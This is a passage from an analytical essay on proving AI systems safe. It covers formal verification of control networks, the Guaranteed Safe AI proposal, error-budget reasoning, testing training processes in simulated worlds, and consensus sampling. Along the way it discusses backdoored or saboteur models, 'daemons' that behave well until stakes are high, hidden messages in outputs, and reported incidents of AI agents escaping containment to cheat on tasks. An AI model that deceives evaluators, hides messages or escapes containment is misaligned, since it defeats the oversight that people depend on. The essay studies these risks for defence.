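One of the cruise-control networks, with four layers of 64 units, chose unsafe actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to simulated crashes. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the practice drives in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, they could prove it safe except in a small region with very short gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. The proof took about two minutes with their standard settings. The best of the tools that analyse the car and the network together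 took 711 seconds to prove the original network safe for only 0.1 seconds, and from only 0.009 per cent of the starting states.

Another network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship didn't crash in 30,000 test steps, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input range. These actions were dangerous only in particular sequences of gusts, which were extremely rare in the random test wind.

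The largest networks, with 270 ReLU units, advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Teuber and colleagues examined eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, with the other aircraft in level flight. They proved two safe and found thousands of unsafe regions in each of the other six. For example, a network advised a pilot to descend after earlier advice to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. Even the two safe cases had counterexamples once the other aircraft could climb or descend. The analysis left out the network's "clear of conflict" answers.

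Designers could instead use the envelope as a filter while the car is driving, and replace every forbidden action with full braking. Any network behind the filter would then belong to the class without having to be verified. But a poor network could make the car brake constantly, and checking the network beforehand can rule this out.

Both methods rely on the description of the road. Suppose the car in front is driving at 10 metres per second and the one behind at 30, with a gap of 45 metres. The rule allows the car behind to keep its speed. But if both cars brake at 5 metres per second squared, the front one stops after 10 metres and the one behind needs 90, so they collide. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed.

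### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a similar division of work for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the car example, the world model is the equations of motion, and the specification is that the cars never collide. The proposal doesn't depend on how developers built the system or whether anyone can interpret it, just as proof-carrying code doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

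The proposal ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The lower levels consist of increasingly systematic tests. A level 8 verifier can run for a limited time and then bound how much of the range of possibilities it has not covered. Level 9 provides a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a formal proof. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. According to the proposal, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof too long for any human to check.

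Finding such proofs currently takes a lot of expert work. The proposal is to train AI systems to do most of it. They would be trained using only mathematics and computer science, and could act only through a formal theorem prover. If this succeeded, producing certificates would take much less expert work, but people would still have to decide what the certificates should prove. According to the proposal itself, this is difficult for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases.

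World models that include people are also difficult to write. The proposal suggests describing a set of actions a person might take and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. For the two cars, the model could let the front driver brake at any rate up to 5 metres per second squared. The guarantee would then cover more situations, but the car behind would need a gap of more than 80 metres (90 − 10) instead of 40, even before allowing for the time between decisions. If a predictor's answers could influence millions of people, a model that allowed for every possible reaction might leave almost no answers it could safely give.

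The guarantee can also apply to each output instead of the whole system. In one of the proposal's examples, a language model translates programs from C to Rust, and the verifier has to show that each translation behaves the same as the original. Forecasts are harder to verify this way. To prove that 0.8 is the right probability of a flood, the verifier would have to derive 0.8 from the world model, and a world model that good could produce the forecast without the predictor.

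Since 2024, work on the verifier has advanced more visibly than work on the other two components, although the 2026 competition still didn't require certificates. Bengio co-wrote the 2024 proposal and also worked on the 2026 theorem about the Predictor. That theorem relies on the training process, so it doesn't give a designer a certificate to check for the finished Predictor.

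## How reliable the designer would have to be

The three-line argument fails if the theorem is false, if the predictor doesn't belong to the class, or if the specification leaves out something that matters. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(argument fails) ≤ P(false theorem) + P(not a member) + P(wrong specification).

The inequality holds even if the errors are connected. The sum is never too low, though it would be three times the true probability if all three errors always occurred together.

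Suppose a predictor's failure could kill millions of people, and people will accept a one-in-a-million chance that the argument for its safety is wrong. If that chance is divided equally among the theorem, the predictor's membership in the class, and the specification, each can have about a one-in-three-million chance of being wrong. An unequal split helps little, because a designer who was certain of the theorem and the membership would still have to keep the chance of a wrong specification below one in a million. A probabilistic theorem also uses up part of the accepted chance, even if the theorem is true. The bound that Bengio and colleagues prove, C_bad × R_shell, was one in a million in the invented example above, which would leave no room for mistakes.

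A failed argument doesn't always lead to harm. If somebody forgets to clip the predictor 0.3 + 0.4x, its answers still lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If only one failed argument in 1,000 led to disaster, the three chances could add up to one in 1,000 and the risk of disaster would still be one in a million. Such a low rate is more plausible for an ordinary bug, which causes a disaster only if it happens to affect the wrong question, than for a daemon, which would look for whatever the proof had missed. A designer who wants the proof to exclude daemons should therefore assume that a failed argument could well lead to disaster.

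### How often careful arguments are wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a very low estimate of risk is worth if the argument behind it may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure further would make almost no difference to the total.

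Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimated risk is moderate, a flaw could equally well mean that the true risk is lower, but that an estimate so close to zero has hardly any room to fall.

Ord and colleagues also look for evidence of how often arguments fail. According to one statistical model, biomedical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received the scrutiny that the top journals do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a mistake can be fatal. Ord and colleagues think people who estimate risks make arithmetic errors less often than that, but not by many orders of magnitude, and they consider one error in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess.

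Ord and colleagues also examine the safety report for RHIC, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance of this below two in a billion per year of operation, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error in the argument is about 0.3 per cent. To keep that chance to one in three million, each step could have only a one-in-90-million chance of error.

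Experts had checked the argument, but it did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that the Earth has survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion was probably right even though the argument for it was wrong.

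A computer-checked proof can remove most calculation errors. It does much less to prevent the other two kinds of error that Ord and colleagues distinguish, an inadequate model and an inadequate theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution to the explosion. A proof checker could have accepted every line of their calculation without detecting the omission. In the three-line argument, a mistake like this would usually be in the specification or the world model behind it.

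Several independent arguments are safer than one. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate at once, that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, which dangerous ones would have to do, and that certain dense stars wouldn't have survived if such black holes could swallow the Earth quickly. If each of three arguments is enough on its own to establish safety and has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, however, when the same people with the same training write all three.

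### Errors that recur and errors that predictors share

Suppose 10,000 towns each use a different flood predictor from the same class, and each membership check has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one check is wrong is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To bring this down to one in three million, each check could be wrong with a chance of only about one in 30 billion.

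Now suppose every check is right, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the theorem is false. Most likely nothing is wrong, but if the theorem is false, all 10,000 towns lose their guarantee at once. A wrong specification has the same effect, as do some membership errors, such as a bug in the checker or the miscalculated noise in the private training program.

The expected number of towns without a valid guarantee is one in both cases. If a single dangerous predictor could cause a global catastrophe, the recurring error is much worse, because it makes at least one failure likely. If the damage stays local, the shared error may be worse, because no neighbouring town would have a predictor people could still trust.

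The same distinction applies to one predictor that answers many questions. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula for the chance that software gets through n independent uses without a dangerous failure:

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The chance that the software has no dangerous fault is q, and the chance that it fails on any one use if it has such a fault is f. With q = 0.99 and f = 1/10,000, the chance of failure on the first use is one in a million, and the chance of getting through a million uses is 99 per cent. Software that certainly has a fault, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, is equally risky on the first use but has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million.

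A correct proof that the predictor is safe holds however often people use it, so the designer takes the risk of being wrong once instead of a million times.

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how the certification of aircraft software works. A successful type of airliner may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights but have only about 1,000 test flights, far too few to predict failure-free operation for the whole life of the type. The authorities instead examine the software closely to gain initial confidence that it has no faults, and the tests then need to support only the first six months with a small fleet. Six months without a failure then justify a larger fleet for the next six. A flood predictor could enter service in the same gradual way, but this is little protection against a daemon that behaves well until the stakes are high.

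### What safety engineers are prepared to claim

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses how small the chance of a dangerous fault could credibly be. One example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody tried to claim it was fault-free. It was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might be "perfect", which here means it would never fail critically because of a design fault.

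If two complicated systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, the pair may fail far more often than once in a million, because both tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Two forecasting models that each miss one flood in 1,000 could miss the same floods. Littlewood and Rushby prove that multiplication is valid when one system, here the backup, is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no faults. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't affect whether the main system fails on a given demand. So if p_A is the main system's failure rate and p_B is the chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most p_A × p_B.

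These two numbers are uncertain, and doubts about them may have a common source, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults that could affect both systems. With p_A = 1/1,000, p_B = 1/100 and C = 1/100,000, the total is about 1 in 50,000. If better engineering lowers both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total remains slightly above 1 in 100,000 because of C.

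An incident on 8 February 2005 shows what C stands for. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used commands from the one it rated as healthier. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had made the same conceptual mistake in both safeguards about how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

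British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, whatever the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby think a smaller C could be plausible for a system whose two channels share almost nothing except a short list of safety requirements. The table compares some of these figures with the designer's allowance.

| Possible error | Chance | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|
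| A mistake in one simple calculation | 1 in 1,000 | Ord and colleagues |
| A critical fault in a very simple, thoroughly analysed safety system | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Littlewood and Rushby |
| A fault common to two separate safety systems, cautious value | 1 in 100,000 | Littlewood and Rushby |
| The same, most optimistic value | 1 in 10 million | Littlewood and Rushby |
| A failure of one part of the three-line argument | 1 in 3 million | Equal split of one in a million |

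Only the most optimistic value is low enough, and it is for systems whose whole purpose fits into a sentence, such as "shut down the reactor when it overheats". Littlewood and Rushby also warn that a system with a valid proof of correctness can still be imperfect, because the proof shows only that the system meets its specification, which may be wrong.

A designer could copy the architecture and put a very simple, possibly perfect filter behind a predictor that has done well in tests. For ordinary errors, the chance of harm is the chance that the predictor makes a harmful error multiplied by the chance that the filter misses it. But if the predictor contains a daemon that is certain to attempt something harmful sooner or later, the first chance is 1, and all the protection has to come from the filter.

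### Testing the training process in simulated worlds

Testing could in principle provide the missing evidence, but testing one finished predictor shows little if it might behave well in the test and misbehave when it has a better opportunity. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposes testing the code that trains the model instead. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, says the idea is loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research.

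The designer builds many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and inhabitants. In each world, the same code trains a new model, the inhabitants use it, and a short program checks for failure, such as the AI taking control or killing everyone. In a simulation, the designer can let events run to the end, which would be reckless in reality. The check is also easier to write, since a program can count the survivors.

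If the process fails in a fraction p of such worlds, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. After 300 runs without a failure, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the designer needs about three million runs without a failure, each of which includes training a model from scratch.

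Even then, a process with a failure rate of one in a million would pass the test 5 per cent of the time. Reducing this chance to one in a million would take about 14 million runs.

The models in these runs also have to stay inside their simulations. If containment fails in one run in a million, the chance of at least one escape in three million runs is 95 per cent. An escape could be dangerous, because the models are being tested to find out whether they are harmless. In September 2026, Bengio described incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks. These incidents suggest that present containment is nowhere near reliable enough.

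Kalai points out that the guarantee covers only new worlds drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so the real world has to be a plausible draw from that distribution. If failures are K times as common among the worlds we might actually be in as among the simulated ones, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3K/n. K has the same role as the enrichment factor in the theorem about training, and nobody can measure K. The engineers whose radar system mistook the rising moon for a missile attack would have left the moon out of all three million simulations, so the simulations would not have revealed that error.

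Small inaccuracies can matter too. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), which is about systems that recommend products or media, warns that slight errors in simulating users' responses can compound and give misleading results about the users' long-term welfare. An error that grows by 1 per cent a day is about 38 times as large after a year.

Kalai answers that a wide range of simulated worlds is still better than a single detailed one. If the single simulation is wrong, the designer learns nothing reliable, whereas a varied collection may reveal the problem in at least one world. He compares this to trying a medicine on many people, or even on animals, before taking it oneself. That is a good reason to run such tests, and a few hundred runs might well expose a bad training process, but they wouldn't come close to establishing a failure rate as low as one in a million.

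### Needing only some of the models to be safe

The designer can also try to lower the demand itself. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a way to combine several models that is safe if enough of them are, even if nobody knows which ones. It needs to know how probable each model was to produce a given answer, which a language model can calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. The designer chooses a number s of the k models to rely on and a number of rounds R. The method then works as follows:

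1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly this answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that chance.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failures, give no answer.

Suppose three models write flood notices for a town, and the designer sets s = 2. Two are safe, and the third belongs to a saboteur who wants people to stay at home.

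| Notice | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Saboteur's model | Average of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the north road | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Leave by the south road | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Stay at home | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003% |

If the town picked a model at random and used its notice, it would tell people to stay at home a third of the time. Consensus sampling almost always rejects the stay-at-home notice, because the two safe models would almost never write it. Each round has about a 45 per cent chance of producing an accepted notice. After ten rounds, the chance that the town still has no notice is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25 per cent.

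The safety theorem states that, for every set U of unsafe answers,

chance of an answer in U ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models,

where a model's risk is its own chance of giving an answer in U. In the example, the bound is ten in a million, and the actual chance is about 2.2 in a million.

The proof first bounds the chance of returning a particular answer in one round. The chance of drawing that answer is the average of the k probabilities the models give it, and multiplying by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s lowest. That average can't exceed the average over any fixed choice of s models, including the s safest. Summing over all the answers in U and over R rounds gives the theorem.

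The theorem holds for every set U at once, so nobody has to write down which answers are unsafe. This removes much of the specification as a possible source of error, at least for harms that a single answer can cause, such as a hidden security hole in a program or a secret message in a picture. Such a message can be impossible to detect from the picture alone.

With several models, the designer could also use a moderately reliable argument that each one belongs to the safe class, instead of a single extremely reliable argument. Suppose each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. The chance that fewer than two of three models are safe is about one in 3,400. The chance that fewer than three of five are safe is about one in 100,000, and the chance that fewer than four of seven are safe is about one in three million.

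Again, the models may not fail independently. If the seven developers all use similar data and methods, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that these make most of the models unsafe, the total risk is at least one in 1,000. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, such as a secret trigger that a saboteur has planted in one model, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safety training and often work on many models at once.

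The models must also be very safe to begin with, because the theorem multiplies their risk by R. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) suggests that present models may have something like a 5 per cent chance of giving in to a jailbreak, and a limit of ten times that is useless. He says he does not know how to get the good models. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so the risks accumulate. If the limit is one in 100,000 per answer, it is 1 per cent for 1,000 answers.

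### The price of abstaining

The method often gives no answer if the safe models disagree. Define the overlap of two models by taking the lower of their two probabilities for each possible answer and adding these up. The two safe models above have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most

(1 − overlap/2)ᴿ,

whatever the third model does. An overlap of 0.2 gives 0.9ᴿ, or about 35 per cent after ten rounds. For long texts the overlap can be exponentially small, because two good models rarely choose the same thousand words. The method would then almost never answer.

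The method is more promising for predictors that return a single number, but even a small difference between their answers prevents agreement. If one always returns 0.80 for a question and another always returns 0.81, their overlap is zero. Rounding to the nearest tenth makes both answers 0.8. For three such predictors and s = 2, the method then amounts to a majority vote that can end without a result.

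Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures, in what they call a sanity check. For each of 30 prompts, they compared two ordinary sources with one that hid an invented credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37 per cent of the prompts when allowed one round, and answered all of them when allowed four. Thirty successes are weak evidence, because the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent by the rule of three (3/30), or 12 per cent by the paper's own, slightly more cautious interval. The hidden numbers were also easy to catch, because the third source gave its own picture a probability of 1.

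*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. It records what happened in failed rounds and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe. This may help if the identification is right, but it can't stop disagreement from raising the risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that never abstains multiplies the risk by a factor of at least 1 divided by the chance that a round of their own method succeeds. In the flood example, this minimum is only 1/0.45, or about 2.2. For long texts with hardly any overlap, it could be extremely large.

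### The dispute over specifying harm

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that consensus sampling can't help with harm that comes from combining many answers that are harmless on their own, or from a technology's effects on society. A proof that covers such harm needs a world model and a specification, and the two sides in the debate over guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether these could ever be reliable enough.

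The critics point out that a proof is about symbols. It can show that a drone's software follows its rules, but whether the drone hits somebody also depends on the wind, the sensors and the people below. Self-driving cars are much simpler than a general predictor, and companies have spent heavily on their safety, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Biology is harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a machine that makes DNA, where the risk of harmful use must stay below a conservative limit. Critics reply that calculating this risk exactly would require simulating how a new virus affects a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes, and scientists had stripped that cell down to the minimum. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, someone would first have to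 measure the state of the body.

The critics add that a buyer couldn't easily confirm that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. This is a hardware version of the membership problem. They accept that AI may soon find proofs much faster than people, but they see less evidence that it will produce the models and measurements the proofs need.

Those who pursue guarantees reply that they don't have to verify today's machines, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify, just as a designer can choose a class whose theorem is easy to prove. They also argue that physicists already know the basic laws of everyday matter, and that engineers have well-tested models and safety margins for bridges and aircraft. They add that such proofs may have seen little use so far because they take a lot of work, which AI could reduce.

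A guarantee also doesn't require an exact simulation. The DNA machine could accept only sequences that someone has shown to be harmless. It would reject many useful orders, as consensus sampling rejects many good answers, but the proof would need only a sufficient condition for safety, not a complete theory of disease.

This last reply is the best one, and it works where a simple condition on the machine rules out the harm. The car that always keeps its braking distance is an example, provided the car in front behaves as the model assumes. The reply works less well for a predictor whose answers people read, discuss and act on, because no known condition on the text of an answer rules out harmful consequences while still allowing most useful answers.

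The error budget makes the critics' case stronger in one way. They only have to show that nobody could justify a figure like one in three million for the chance that a specification omits something important, not that a good specification is impossible. Castle Bravo, the RHIC report and the A340 all came from fields with much better models than anyone has of how millions of people respond to advice.

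But the critics' argument is weaker when the same proofs are used to reduce risk rather than to guarantee safety. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. If software faults caused a fifth of those losses, a perfect proof of the software would reduce the chance of losing a spacecraft from 50 to 40 per cent. That wouldn't guarantee a safe landing, but a space agency would have good reason to pay for the proof.
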